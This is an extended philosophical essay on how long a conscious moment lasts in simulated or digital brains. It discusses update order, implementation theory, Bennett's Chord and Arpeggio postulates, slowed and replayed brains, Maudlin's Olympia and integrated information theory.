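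Under Bennett's other method, a new moment begins only when a chosen high-level description of the brain changes. If the description is "hearing *re*" and it stays true for 3,000 time steps, all 3,000 belong to one moment. A shorter time step would put more states into the moment without adding any moments. This fits Meeker's observation that thoughts change slowly, but it doesn't show that a thought requires many states, because the description is true of each state individually. The number of moments also depends on how detailed the description is. "Hearing *re*" gives one moment, while a description that includes every change in loudness might give dozens.

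Justin Riddle and Jonathan Schooler (2024), in *Hierarchical consciousness*, propose a physical test for which windows matter. In their model, the brain contains many "observer windows", systems that combine information, such as single neurons or whole regions of cortex. Each window has its own speed, and smaller ones are generally faster. Activity within a window is closely synchronised, while separate windows exchange information with a slight lag. They place a person's ordinary unified experience in the top window of the hierarchy, which is slow but draws on the faster windows below it.

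This would explain how fast neural events contribute to slow experiences without each producing a separate thought. But it does not imply that each brain has only one stream of conscious moments, because Riddle and Schooler leave open whether some or all of the lower windows are conscious too. Synchrony can show which groups of neurons belong together without showing when one moment of the top window ends and the next begins.

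### A run of states as one larger state

Another of Bennett's results raises the possibility that the choice between one state and many is only a matter of description. Any run of a fixed length can be treated as one enlarged state. If S₁, S₂ and so on are the computed states of the brain, define:

- H₁ = (S₁, S₂, …, S₅₀₀)
- H₂ = (S₂, S₃, …, S₅₀₁)

A single enlarged state, H, contains exactly the same information as a run of 500 states, so any rule that assigns an experience to the run also assigns it to H. Two people could therefore agree about everything the machine does and everything the patient experiences, even if one says that each moment is a run of 500 states and the other says that it is one enlarged state.

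The result weakens Meeker's argument that overlapping runs count against discrete observer moments. The enlarged states, like the original ones, form a discrete series with one state at each time step. Overlap makes neighbouring moments very similar, but it does not make the series continuous. Meeker can still say that neighbouring moments share parts, so they aren't self-contained units.

Part of the philosophical dispute may also be about description. Christoph Hoerl, in *Temporal experience and the philosophy of perception*, finds it surprisingly difficult to say exactly how the standard models differ. But changing the description cannot settle whether the patient's experience at a given time depends only on the brain's state at that time or also on earlier states that no longer exist. H₁ is a single item in the mathematics, but by the time the computer reaches the last of its 500 states,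 the other 499 are in the past, and the computer may have kept no copy of them.

Suppose two digital brains start in the same state. Within 50 milliseconds, one hears a very short *do* followed by *mi*, and the other a very short *re* followed by *mi*. By the end, every trace of the first note has vanished and the two brains are again in exactly the same state. This is very unlikely, but a program that rounds its numbers can erase small differences. If a conscious moment depends only on the current state, both brains now have the same experience. If it depends on the run of states over the 50 milliseconds, one has an experience of *do* followed by *mi* and the other an experience of *re* followed by *mi*.

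If someone immediately asks both patients which note came before *mi*, they will give the same answer, since their brains are in the same state and receive the same question. On the run reading, at least one of them has just experienced two notes in order but cannot correctly say what the first one was. This is possible, since people do forget things almost at once, but it is uncomfortable for a functionalist, who explains experience by what it causes. On this reading, the difference between the two patients' experiences has no effect on what they do afterwards.

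The run reading also has to explain how the parts of the run contribute. Some extensional theorists, including Ian Phillips, hold that the longer stretch of experience is more basic than its parts, so later events can help determine what someone experienced earlier. Chuard objects that the idea of a whole experience determining its parts over time is either inconsistent or conflicts with common assumptions about the mechanisms behind experience. It clearly conflicts with them in a digital brain, because S₅₀₀ cannot change anything in S₁. Phillips could reply that S₅₀₀ need not act on S₁, just as a goal in the last minute can make an earlier goal the first of two without changing the earlier goal. But the later goal affects only how we describe the earlier one, and what an experience was like seems to be more than a later description of it.

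The view that a conscious moment is a run of machine states is easier to defend if it also requires the last state to contain a trace of the earlier notes. The patients could then report whatever order of notes they had experienced. But since the last state would contain everything they could report, the argument for also requiring the run would have to be that experience is an activity, and that an activity requires the machine to go from one state to the next.

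## Whether what the computer does between time steps matters

All the neurons in a living brain change at once, while an ordinary processor changes only one number, or a few, at a time. Between one simulated brain state and the next, the computer's memory therefore passes through arrangements that match no state of the brain. Functionalists usually treat this as an engineering detail, but if a conscious moment is an activity, critics can reasonably ask whether the computer's activity is the right kind.

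### One number at a time

Suppose a simulated brain has only two neurons, A and B, and at each time step each neuron takes the other's previous value. A starts at 1 and B at 0, so after one step A should be 0 and B should be 1. If the program updates A first and overwrites its old value, B will copy the new value and both will end at 0. The result depends on the order of the updates, and nothing in the brain corresponds to that order.

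Programmers avoid the error by calculating every new value from the old ones, storing the results in a second area of memory, and then copying them back one by one. The order in which neurons are updated no longer affects the result, but during the copying some neurons have new values while others still have old ones.

Fekete and Edelman (2012), in *The (lack of) mental life of some machines*, think that what the computer does between time steps matters a great deal. They picture three variables as the three dimensions of a cube, with the old values at one corner and the new values at the opposite corner. The brain changes all three together, so it follows a single path through the inside of the cube. A computer that overwrites them one at a time moves along the edges and stops at two other corners on the way. The brain's path misses these corners, whichever of the six possible orders the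 computer uses. They conclude that the simulation fits the brain only partially and intermittently.

If each overwrite takes equally long, the memory in this example holds a complete brain state a third of the time. With n variables the share is 1/n, so for 100 billion neurons with one variable each, it would be one part in 100 billion. A shorter time step does not raise the share, because the computer still has to overwrite every variable at each step.

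A shorter step makes the cube smaller. In the earlier example, the decaying voltage changes by about 50 microvolts in a tenth of a millisecond, which is roughly the size of the noise in recordings of brain tissue, and by half a microvolt in a microsecond. If the step is short enough, even a half-updated memory therefore describes a state very close to one the brain could have been in, with some neurons slightly ahead of others.

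A neuron in the middle of a spike is an exception, since its voltage can change by tens of millivolts in a tenth of a millisecond. But the spike takes at least 0.15 milliseconds to cross a chemical synapse, so the neurons on the other side could not yet have responded to the difference.

Fekete and Edelman could answer that only the *described* state is close to a brain state. The memory still changes in jumps, and during a calculation the processor holds partial sums that describe no neuron at all. They conclude that if machines can be conscious, they must be analogue systems that change continuously in time, as the brain does. This would rule out every digital computer, including one with a separate processor for each neuron, because each of those processors also works in steps. That conclusion is much stronger than the cube alone supports, because the cube is about the order of updates,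 and a machine that updated all three variables together would never visit the extra corners.

### Two minds a tenth of a millisecond apart

A programmer could try to meet the objection by keeping a complete brain state in memory at all times. The program would overwrite the old state only after it had finished calculating the new one. Fekete and Edelman reply that the computer would then contain two minds, one slightly behind the other.

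| Stage | Main area of memory | Working area |
|---|---|---|
| Program has calculated S₁ | S₀ | S₁ |
| Program has copied S₁ back | S₁ | S₁ |
| Program has calculated S₂ | S₁ | S₂ |
| Program has copied S₂ back | S₂ | S₂ |

Each area goes through the brain states in the right order, with the main area lagging behind the other. If going through those states is enough for a mind, there seem to be two minds. Switching between the areas instead of copying does not quite solve the problem. One area then holds S₀, S₂, S₄ and the other S₁, S₃, S₅, so each looks like an emulation with a time step twice as long.

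The best reply is that neither area produces its next state alone. S₁ in the main area leads to S₂ in the working area, which leads to S₂ in the main area, so a single chain of causes runs through both. If one clerk works out a firm's accounts each day and another copies them into a ledger that the first uses the next day, the firm has one set of accounts, even though there are two copies of it for part of the day.

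It is less clear whether minds work like accounts. A functionalist's rule for deciding which systems have a mind does not settle how many minds a system has, so the functionalist also needs a rule for counting them. But even if there were two minds, they would have the same experiences a tenth of a millisecond apart, and the doctor's patient would still wake up. The argument makes it harder for functionalists to say how many minds the computer has, but gives little reason to think it has none.

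### Chalmers on what it takes to run a program

Fekete and Edelman require, more generally, that the match between computer and brain depend on the computer itself and not on how an observer describes it. Chalmers shares this concern. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had argued that any ordinary object, such as a rock, runs every program of a certain simple kind. A rock is in a slightly different physical state at each moment, so one can label its successive states with the successive states of the program. If Putnam were right, we would learn almost nothing about a computer from the fact that it runs a brain's program.

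In papers from the 1990s, Chalmers answered with a stricter account of what it takes to implement a computation:

1. The system's physical states fall into groups, and each group corresponds to one state of the program.
2. Whenever the system is in a state from one group, it reliably causes itself to enter a state from the group that the program specifies next.
3. This must hold for states that the system could have been in, as well as for those it goes through.
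4. If the program's state has many components, such as the values for separate neurons, each component must have its own physical part.

The rock fails because nobody can say what it would have done if one "neuron" had been different, but the computer passes because changing one stored voltage would change its later states in the way the program requires.

The account specifies which state leads to which but sets no condition on how the system gets from one to the other, so it appears to let us ignore the in-between states. Engineers also ignore in-between states when they describe a chip. A wire has neither value while its voltage is halfway between the levels for 0 and 1, but nobody concludes from this that the chip isn't computing.

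Putnam's trick also depended on being free to choose which states to label, so something has to limit which states we may ignore. The computer's program itself distinguishes finished states from unfinished ones. It records which step it has reached, begins the next step only when the current one is complete, and sends commands to the muscles only from finished states. An engineer who knew nothing about brains could tell which states are finished by studying the machine.

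One can ignore only so much of what the computer does. Someone who checked it once an hour might find a correct brain state every time, but those matches would not show that the right events connected the states. If Chalmers's "fine enough grain" requires a state every tenth of a millisecond, one may ignore the 99,999 clock cycles between two such states, but each of those states must still match the brain's.

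This answers the complaint that the match is up to the observer. It doesn't show that experience depends only on what an implementation requires, which Fekete and Edelman deny. To defend that claim, Chalmers has to rely on his arguments about gradual replacement. If calculations between steps could alter experience, changing the order of the updates might change the patient's experience of red into one of blue without changing what the patient says. Fekete and Edelman can avoid that result by saying that the patient has no experience under any order. They then have to explain how experience disappears as stepped parts that do the same job replace continuous ones, or deny that stepped parts could do that job.

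### Chord and Arpeggio

Bennett takes a middle position, in which experience may be functional and still depend on timing. He raised the problem in his doctoral thesis (Bennett, 2025) and called it the Temporal Gap. His paper *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, published in May 2026, gives it a mathematical form.

His example has three possible states, a, b and c, and two conditions. Condition p holds in states a and c, while condition q holds in b and c. Suppose a system goes from a to b. Within those two steps p has held and q has held, but they have never held together, because that happens only in c and the system was never in c. In general:

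- if p and q hold together at some time in a window, then p holds at some time in it and q holds at some time in it;
- if p holds at some time and q holds at some time, it does not follow that they ever hold together.

For the patient, p might be the brain condition that goes with seeing red, and q the one that goes with seeing something round. Seeing a red ball requires both. Bennett asks whether the two conditions must hold at the same instant or only within the same conscious moment.

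He states two answers, which he names Chord and Arpeggio (StrongSync and WeakSync in an earlier draft). According to Chord, a person has an experience only if all its ingredients hold at the same instant within the window, like notes struck together. According to Arpeggio, each ingredient must hold at some time in the window, but in at least one case a person has the experience even though the ingredients never all hold at once. The two answers are incompatible because such a case is impossible if Chord is true. Both give only necessary conditions, so a system that met either one might still have no experience.

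The mathematics does not favour Chord over the alternative, as Bennett says himself. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, describe the central result as a standard fact of modal logic, the logic of what holds sometimes or always. One can also redescribe a run of states as a single larger state, so "each ingredient occurs within the window" can itself be a condition that holds all at once. Bennett's title, *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, therefore overstates his theorem, which proves this only on the assumption that Chord is true.

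### Machines that do one thing at a time

Bennett's result about computers uses concurrency capacity, his term for the largest number of contributors that can be active at the same step. If an experience needs n contributors together and the machine's capacity is below n, the machine can never have that experience under Chord. This follows directly from the definition of capacity. A longer window does not help, because a processor that activates three contributors one at a time has activated them all after three steps but never activates them together, however long it runs.

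A machine with a capacity of 1 could not produce any experience that needs two or more simultaneous contributors. This conflicts with Marchal's hypothesis as usually understood, because a single very fast processor would lack experiences that a network with one processor per neuron might have, even if both computed the same brain states. The patient would have to ask the doctor about the hardware as well as the substitution level. A more detailed simulation on the same processor would not help.

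Chord is also open to a version of Chalmers's fading qualia argument. An engineer could start with one processor for each of the n neurons that an experience needs, then replace two of the processors with one that is twice as fast and handles the two neurons in turn. The network would compute the same brain states on schedule, and the patient would behave as before. But the capacity would drop to n − 1, so under Chord the experience would be impossible. Either the experience would vanish suddenly because two processors out of billions had merged, or it depended less on simultaneity than Chord requires.

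Bennett could reply that most experiences need fewer contributors than the brain has neurons, and that the richest experiences would disappear first as processors merged. The patient would then lose experiences gradually while insisting that nothing had changed, which is the situation Chalmers finds implausible. Someone who accepts Block's or Mogensen's replies to the original argument may accept that situation here too.

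Many transistors in a real processor switch during the same clock cycle, and most computers have several processors, so their activity is not strictly sequential. Bennett acknowledges this and says that the practical question is which physical scale of simultaneous activity matters. Until someone answers that question, nobody can say what capacity a given computer has or use the theorem to determine whether the doctor's computer passes.

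He proposes building two systems that give the same reports, one with high capacity and one with low. For each, researchers would measure the shortest window in which every ingredient occurs and the shortest in which they all occur together. Under Chord, experience should follow the second measurement, while under Arpeggio it may follow the first. Researchers could make both measurements if they knew what the ingredients were. But they would also need to know which system was conscious, and asking would not tell them because the systems are designed to give the same answers.

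### Evidence from synchronised neurons

Bennett regards Chord as the better working hypothesis because of three findings about the brain. One comes from masking experiments, in which a second stimulus can prevent people from seeing the first. Gamma rhythms in distant parts of the cortex briefly synchronised when people saw the first stimulus. They were less synchronised when people missed it, even though activity within each area could be much the same.

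The other findings come from magnetic stimulation of the cortex. When people are awake, a pulse to one part sets off activity that spreads to other parts. In deep sleep without dreams, the response is strong but stays near the stimulated site. A numerical index of the response's spread and variety also distinguishes waking from sleep and anaesthesia, and helps to assess patients with brain injuries.

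Bennett says that these findings do not prove Chord and that his preference for it could be defeated. The case is weaker than that suggests. Two areas can keep a fixed rhythm while one runs several milliseconds behind the other, so synchrony in this sense does not require both to be active at the same instant. Activity that spreads from one area to another after a pulse is a sequence of events, so it resembles an arpeggio at least as much as a chord. The findings support the idea that parts of a conscious brain must communicate, which most theories of consciousness already accept.

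They also cannot show whether neurons must fire together in physical time or only in a program's simulated time. In a living brain, neurons that fire together in the pattern of activity also fire together in physical time, so no recording of its activity can settle this. A sequential computer could simulate the same gamma rhythm perfectly, with two areas firing at 3.2 milliseconds of simulated time, while calculating one area before the other. Someone who thinks synchrony matters because of its effects on other neurons will expect simulated synchrony to work as well.

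### Stored values and active operations

Bennett's two postulates agree about a system if it meets a condition he calls persistence, which requires each ingredient, once it holds, to keep holding until the end of the window. All the ingredients then hold together from the moment the last one starts to hold.

A computer that performs one operation at a time can still hold billions of values in memory at once. For example, if a processor writes one value at cycle 1, another at cycle 40,000 and a third at cycle 90,000, and leaves them unchanged until cycle 100,000, all three exist together for the last 10,000 cycles. If stored values count as ingredients, a single processor can satisfy Chord. It fails only if an ingredient has to be an operation in progress.

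It is hard to find a definition of "ingredient" that excludes the computer's stored values and keeps the brain's activity. Suppose that only spikes count, and that each neuron involved fires once in a 50-millisecond moment. If n contributions begin at independent random times in a moment of length T, and each lasts for a time d, the chance that all of them overlap at some instant is:

chance = n × r^(n−1) − (n − 1) × r^n, where r = d/T

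| How long each contribution lasts | 2 contributors | 3 contributors | 10 contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 4% | 0.1% | Practically zero |
| 10 ms | 36% | 10% | 0.0004% |
| 25 ms | 75% | 50% | 1% |
| Until the end of the moment | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Real neurons are not independent, and synchrony would raise these figures a lot. But an experience that depended on thousands of neurons would need nearly all of them to fire within the same millisecond. The brain can satisfy Chord more easily if the ingredients last longer, as the voltage changes after a spike do. Such ingredients are more like stored values, because the voltage keeps a trace of earlier inputs.

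*Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* (Bennett, 2026), an expanded account that has not been peer reviewed, seems to allow this. It defines an ingredient as a physical fact about the system, such as a spike, a membrane voltage or the state of a synapse. It also accepts that persistence can close the Temporal Gap, but the gap reopens if the window is much longer than the ingredients last. The charge in a memory cell is also a physical fact, and the computer can keep it for as long as the window requires.

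Perrier and Bennett instead distinguish between what is stored and what is active. They discuss programs that are built around an AI language model and can store notes and retrieve them when needed. An ingredient of such a program is active only if it is present in a way that can affect the model's next piece of processing. A rule about privacy is stored but not active if it sits in the program's storage without affecting what the program does next.

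This is a sensible distinction, but for a digital brain the result depends on what "next" means. If it means the next clock cycle, almost everything in memory is inactive, because the processor will read only a few numbers. The whole brain state is active if "next" means the next time step, when the processor will read every neuron's value. The time step is the better choice for a functionalist, because it is the interval over which the computer does what the brain does.

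Bennett also holds that the ingredients of an experience must act on one another at the same time, which would count against passive memory. Neurons hardly meet that standard either, because each spike takes time to reach the next neuron.

### How simultaneous a brain can be

These delays put a limit on the brain itself, which *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* works out. Bennett adds to Chord the requirement that the parts involved in an experience exchange signals in both directions within the window. If signals travel at speed v and the window lasts θ, two parts that communicate directly can be at most vθ/2 apart, since the signal has to go there and back. Parts that communicate through others can be further apart. The largest distance D across the whole system is:

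D ≤ κ × v × θ

Here κ is half the number of links separating the two parts that are the most links apart. It is 1 if everything communicates through a central hub and ½ if every part communicates directly with every other. In Bennett's example, a window of 20 milliseconds and a speed of 10 metres a second allow 20 centimetres with a hub and 10 centimetres with direct communication.

The formula also gives the shortest possible window for a system of a given size. A human brain is about 15 centimetres long, so at the illustrative speed of 5 metres a second used earlier, the window would have to last at least 30 milliseconds with a hub and 60 without one. These figures are similar to the threshold for telling two flashes apart, which is a different kind of evidence about the length of a conscious moment. But they depend on the assumption that one experience requires a round trip across the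 whole brain, and many fibres conduct much faster than 5 metres a second.

Bennett also looked at published measurements of the nerve fibres that join the two halves of the brain, in 15 primates from 14 species. Signals take longer to cross in larger brains, but in the fit he reports for fibres of typical thickness, the delay is only about 1.7 times as long in a brain ten times as heavy. Any experience that needs information from both halves must last at least as long as this delay. His computer model of messages between sites on a circle also breaks down at about the size the formula predicts. But a moment in the model qualifies as unified only if every exchange finishes in time, so the agreement with the formula is no evidence that consciousness works this way.

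A computer easily meets the requirement for exchange. Signals in wires and optical fibres travel at very roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, so with a 50-millisecond window, a machine with a hub could be 10,000 kilometres across. A sequential program also meets the requirement, because its simulated neurons can send many signals back and forth in 500 time steps. The only requirement that counts against such a program is the one for a shared instant.

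That demand is difficult to justify because parts of the brain cannot affect one another instantly. A signal travelling at 5 metres a second takes 20 milliseconds to pass between neurons 10 centimetres apart, so two such neurons that fire at exactly the same time cannot affect each other until then. If one fired a hundredth of a millisecond later, the only difference would be that its signals arrived later, and most neurons would respond in the same way. The neurons that compare sounds from the two ears are more sensitive to timing, but they too depend on when signals reach them, not on the state of the whole brain at one instant.

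Chord therefore needs a tolerance. Its defenders could say that ingredients count as occurring together if they fall within, for example, a millisecond of each other. This would fit the synchrony that experimenters measure, and it would change the result for computers. An emulation that keeps pace with a living body and has a time step of a tenth of a millisecond updates every neuron ten times within each millisecond. All the contributors are then active within the tolerance, however few operations the computer performs at once.

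A defender who insists on strict simultaneity can still exclude this computer, but has to explain why timing differences too brief to affect any neuron should decide whether there is an experience. If the defender allows some tolerance, whether the computer is excluded depends on how quickly it updates all the neurons. If the same program ran a thousand times more slowly, each round of updates would take a tenth of a second, far outside the tolerance, even though it would compute the same brain states.

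## Slowed, paused and replayed brains

If the doctor's computer runs at a thousandth of normal speed, a moment that would have taken 50 milliseconds in the brain takes 50 seconds of physical time. At a thousand times normal speed, it takes 50 microseconds, a small fraction of the duration of a nerve impulse. In both cases the moment lasts 50 milliseconds of simulated time and, with a time step of a tenth of a millisecond, contains 500 states.

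| Speed | Physical length of the moment | Physical time between states | Simulated time that passes in one physical day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousandth of normal | 50 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 86 seconds |
| Normal | 50 milliseconds | 0.1 milliseconds | 1 day |
| A thousand times normal | 50 microseconds | 0.1 microseconds | 2.7 years |

A patient with ordinary eyes and ears would notice the change immediately. If the model ran at a thousandth of normal speed, two flashes half a second apart would reach it half a millisecond apart in simulated time and look like one. To hide the change, the doctor would have to slow everything the patient sees and hears by the same factor, perhaps by simulating the surroundings on the same computer.

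According to functionalism, the patient's experience would then be the same as before. The program's calculations don't use the physical time between states, so the patient goes through the same states in the same order and says the same things about how long a melody seemed to last. The felt length of a moment should therefore follow simulated time.

This shows only that the patient cannot notice or report the change. Someone who thinks experience needs a minimum physical speed can say the slowed patient has no experience but still talks as if nothing had happened. The functionalist can reply with a version of Chalmers's fading qualia argument. The doctor could slow the computer by 1% at a time, reaching a thousandth of normal speed in about 700 steps. If experience needs a minimum speed, it would have to fade or vanish at some point during the slowing, while the patient reasoned as well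 as ever.

### Pauses and delays

Suppose the computer stops for eight hours in the middle of a moment, after 250 of its 500 states. When it starts again, state 251 is exactly what it would have been without the pause. If a conscious moment is a run of states, half of this one happens before the pause and half after it, but the patient experiences no gap. The moment lasts a little over eight hours in physical time. Simulated time seems a better measure of its length, because it leaves out the eight hours in which the simulation didn't change.

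If one state is enough for an experience, the patient might seem to have a single instant of experience that lasts for the whole eight-hour pause, because the computer's memory holds state 250 throughout. A functionalist can avoid this conclusion by saying that experience requires the machine to go from one state to the next, which a paused machine does not do.

Marchal considers delays early in his argument about physics. He imagines a machine that scans a person at the substitution level and destroys the original, and another machine that builds a copy from the record. Marchal argues that if the person survives this, they would also survive a year's delay before the copy was built. The copy's experience would follow directly from the original's last one, and only outside evidence such as a calendar could reveal the delay. In a later step, machines build two copies in different cities, one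 of them after a long delay. Marchal holds that the delay should not affect which city the person expects to wake up in, because they cannot experience it.

His argument eventually depends on much stranger delays. Standish describes Marchal's universal dovetailer, a program that runs every possible program by carrying out a step of one, then a step of another, while continually adding new programs to the rotation. With a million programs in the rotation, each waits for about a million other steps before its next turn, and the wait grows as more are added. A mind that ran as one of these programs would be paused between each of its states and the next.

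In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) imagines a computer with a clock cycle of 1,000 years. At 50 million cycles per moment, one moment would take 50 billion years, more than three times the age of the universe. The machine could even be taken apart and its parts scattered for 999 years of every thousand, and it would still run the same program. Maudlin calls it "exceedingly odd" that such a machine should have an experience, but he sees no way to turn the oddness into a rational objection.

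### Normal timing without the normal causes

A slowed brain loses its normal timing, but each state still depends on the one before. In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) propose a thought experiment that keeps the timing but removes this dependence. A woman sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while researchers record every spike in her brain. They then play the recording back into the same neurons. A voltage clamp forces each neuron's voltage to follow the recording, regardless of any other influence on it.

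Every neuron fires exactly when it did before, and the woman presses the button again. But if neuron A originally made neuron B fire, the clamp now makes B fire, and would do so even if A did not fire. The researchers then separate the neurons in two more steps.

| Step | What the researchers do | What this removes | Who could say that experience ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replay the recording into every neuron | The neurons' effects on one another's firing | Anyone who thinks these effects are essential |
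| 2 | Block all the synapses | Signals across the synapses | Anyone who thinks the chemistry at synapses is essential |
| 3 | Cut out the visual cortex, and eventually scatter all the neurons | The brain's physical structure | Anyone who identifies experience with the brain's electromagnetic field |

The last two steps do not change a single spike. If the woman sees green in step 1 because the right neurons fire at the right times, it is hard to explain why she would stop seeing it when those neurons are on different continents. Gidon and colleagues argue that several leading theories, including global workspace theory, provide no reason for her experience to end at any step without extra assumptions.

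They also point out that replaying the activity of heart cells would still pump blood, and ask why the brain should be different. A functionalist can answer that pumping depends only on how the cells move, while thinking depends on how one event leads to another. Two machines that repeat the recorded moves of a chess match are not playing chess, even though they produce the same positions on the board.

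For this reason, functionalists should say that experience ends in step 1. Maudlin gives essentially this answer to Arnold Zuboff's older version of the story, in which separate devices trigger neurons scattered across the universe. These neurons no longer run the brain's program, because a change in one would not affect the others.

The disagreement could have practical consequences for brain implants, which let some blind people see shapes by stimulating their visual cortex with electrodes. Gidon and colleagues note that if experience requires neurons to affect one another, there must be a limit to how much of the brain an implant can usefully control. Beyond that limit, adding electrodes would reduce what the person sees.

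### Films and idle machinery

Requiring each state to depend on the last creates its own problem, because dependence seems to involve things that never happen. "B depends on A" partly means that B would have been different if A had been different in some way. Standish compares a program that calculates "x or y" with one that calculates "x and y". If x and y are both true, the two programs go through the same states and differ only in what they would have done with other values.

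Marchal used this difference in his movie-graph argument, first published in 1988, to question whether experience depends on physical activity. In Standish's version, an artificial brain is a network of parts that exchange light signals inside a glass plate. A camera films it during an experience. Someone then cuts the connections and projects the film onto the plate, so that each part lights up as it did before. The plate no longer affects what happens, so they can remove it and leave only the projected film. The projector's light has no effect on the sequence of frames either, so they can switch it off. Finally, since motion is relative, a film moving past an observer is equivalent to an observer moving past the film. If the experience depended only on physical activity, it would now depend on whether someone was walking past a strip of film.

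Marchal concludes that experience belongs to the computation, not to physical activity at a particular time and place. On this view, a conscious moment has no length in physical time, and replaying a recording does not make the experience happen again.

Maudlin reaches a different conclusion with a machine that is easier to examine. He starts with a computer called Klara, which stores its data in water troughs that are either full or empty. Suppose Klara has a toothache during one run of its program. Maudlin arranges the troughs in a row, in the order Klara uses them on that run. He then replaces Klara with an arm that moves along the row, filling and emptying the troughs as Klara would have done. The arm's movements don't depend on what is in the troughs, so it hardly computes anything.

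He next puts a float in each trough and connects it to a stopped copy of Klara. If a trough held the wrong amount of water, its float would start the copy, which would complete the run correctly. The whole machine, Olympia, therefore responds to any contents of the troughs as Klara's program requires. But on the run in question, every trough holds the right amount, so no float moves and no copy starts.

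Someone who thinks that running the program is enough for experience must say that Olympia has a toothache but the arm by itself does not, although the same physical activity occurs in both cases. On this view, a thin piece of metal that would jam the copies if they ever started would end the toothache without touching anything. Maudlin rejects this because he holds that what someone experiences at a given time depends only on the physical activity at that time. He concludes that running a program cannot be enough for experience.

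Standish reports the philosopher Colin Klein's objection that Olympia relies on answers another computation has already worked out, so it is not the kind of computation that experience could depend on. Standish's own reply to the argument uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. If that interpretation is true, the troughs hold other contents in other branches of reality, and the copies of Klara run there. But the toothache in this branch would then depend on events in branches that have no effect on it, which is at least as strange as its depending on the piece of metal.

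The argument is a weaker objection to the doctor's offer than it may seem. Building the arm requires knowing in advance everything that will happen during the run, whereas a patient's computer has to respond to events as they happen. Maudlin also accepts that a silicon brain might be conscious. A functionalist can therefore concede that running a program is not enough for consciousness, and also require that each state actively cause the next. A computer that is slowed, or paused and resumed, meets this requirement.

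### A device that does nothing

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) present a simpler version of the same problem in *Does neural computation feel like something?* They simulated five neurons that all fired in response to green light, while red or blue light made only one fire. They recorded the response to green and replayed it with a voltage clamp that injected current only when a neuron departed from the recording.

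If the light was red during the replay, the clamp supplied the missing input and all five neurons fired. If the light was green, the neurons followed the recording on their own and the clamp injected no current. In that case the neurons caused one another to fire exactly as they would have with the clamp switched off, but with it on, they would have responded the same way to any other colour. Gidon and colleagues therefore call the clamp a "counterfactual eraser". Someone who thinks that experience depends on how the system would respond to other inputs must accept that the clamp can change experience even when it injects no current.

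Neurons in a living brain are noisy, so the clamp would have to keep cancelling new noise and restoring the recorded noise. The paradox is therefore clearest in a simulation without noise, but a digital brain could be such a simulation.

This result is awkward for Chalmers, because on his account, whether a system runs a program depends partly on states it could have been in but never enters. He could reply that the clamp is now part of the system and changes its organisation, but he would still have to say that this change can affect an experience in which the clamp plays no part. A functionalist who requires only active causes can say that the experience is unchanged when the light is green.

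### One grain of space and time

Integrated information theory gives a very different account of a conscious moment. Its supporters, led by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, start from the premise that every experience exists for itself, is one specific whole, and has definite limits. They then ask what a physical system would need in order to have these properties. Their answer is cause-effect power, the system's ability to affect and be affected by itself in a way its separate parts could not account for.

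A system also needs a definite grain, meaning the size of its units and the interval over which they change. One could describe a brain in terms of molecules, neurons or whole regions, and over microseconds or minutes. According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), only the grain with the most integrated cause-effect power counts. In principle, a scientist could find it as follows:

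1. Choose some units, such as neurons, and an interval, such as 10 milliseconds.
2. Put the units into each of their possible states, and record how likely every other state is one interval later.
3. From these probabilities, calculate how much the system's current state determines about its own causes and effects.
4. Divide the system where the division makes the least difference, and measure how much cause-effect power is lost. This loss is the system's integrated information, φₛ.
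5. Repeat the process for other units and intervals until one combination gives the highest φₛ.

The method does not automatically favour small units or large ones. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (2016) describes how to compare levels by intervening on the parts at each one. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) considers two simple logic gates that sometimes give the wrong output. Treating the pair as one larger unit can give a higher φₛ than treating the gates separately, depending on how reliable they are.

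Intermediate intervals have an advantage in the brain, which a rough model can illustrate. Suppose one neuron's effect on another builds up with a time constant a, while other activity gradually wipes it out with a time constant b. After an interval Δ, the remaining influence is:

influence = (1 − e^(−Δ/a)) × e^(−Δ/b)

With a at 20 milliseconds and b at 100, both chosen for illustration, this gives:

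| Interval | Influence |
|---|---|
| 1 ms | 0.05 |
| 10 ms | 0.36 |
| 36 ms | 0.58 |
| 100 ms | 0.37 |
| 300 ms | 0.05 |

After 1 millisecond, the first neuron has barely affected the second, and after 300 milliseconds little of its effect remains. The effect peaks at a × ln(1 + b/a), or about 36 milliseconds. If both time constants were five times as long, it would peak at about 180 milliseconds. The real φₛ is much more complicated, but Comolatti and colleagues also expect the time constants of synapses and cells to determine the best interval for neurons.

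Comolatti and colleagues use an interval of about 30 milliseconds, while Tononi and Koch put the length of a conscious snapshot at about 100 milliseconds. Neither figure comes from calculating φₛ for a brain. Comolatti and colleagues assume theirs because it fits the thresholds at which people can put two events in order or see a light flicker, so it adds no evidence about how long a conscious moment lasts beyond those thresholds. Calculating φₛ directly for a brain is infeasible because the number of combinations of units that could contribute to the experience grows so quickly. The seven units in their example have 127 such combinations, and 30 units would have over a billion.

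On this theory, a melody does not have to unfold while someone experiences it. A chain of seven units, each holding a trace from a different 30-millisecond period, can represent 210 milliseconds in a single state. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (Grasso, Hendren and Tononi, 2026) uses "an experience" to mean the shortest snapshot rather than a process in clock time. A conscious moment is therefore one state at the winning grain, although that state spans many faster physical events. These states can also overlap, because Comolatti and colleagues allow a new one to begin at every tick of physical time, perhaps every trillionth of a second, with almost the same experience each time. The theory therefore faces the same problem of how to count experiences as Meeker's overlapping runs.

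Based on the theory, Comolatti and colleagues expect that stimulating one end of such a chain would make a sound seem to happen now, while stimulating the other end would make it seem to have happened earlier. Grasso and colleagues also use the theory to predict that changing the connections between neurons can change an experience even if the neurons' activity and the person's behaviour stay comparable. The prediction about sounds is hard to test because nobody knows where in the brain these chains are, if they exist.

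### States that never occur

According to the theory, the woman who saw the green light loses consciousness in step 1, because the clamp stops her neurons from affecting one another. The clamp that injects no current would also greatly reduce her consciousness, since her neurons could no longer respond in any other way. Gidon and colleagues see no contradiction here within the theory, which is about what a system *is* rather than what it *does*. On this view, even a brain whose neurons are all silent can be conscious, provided they could still affect one another.

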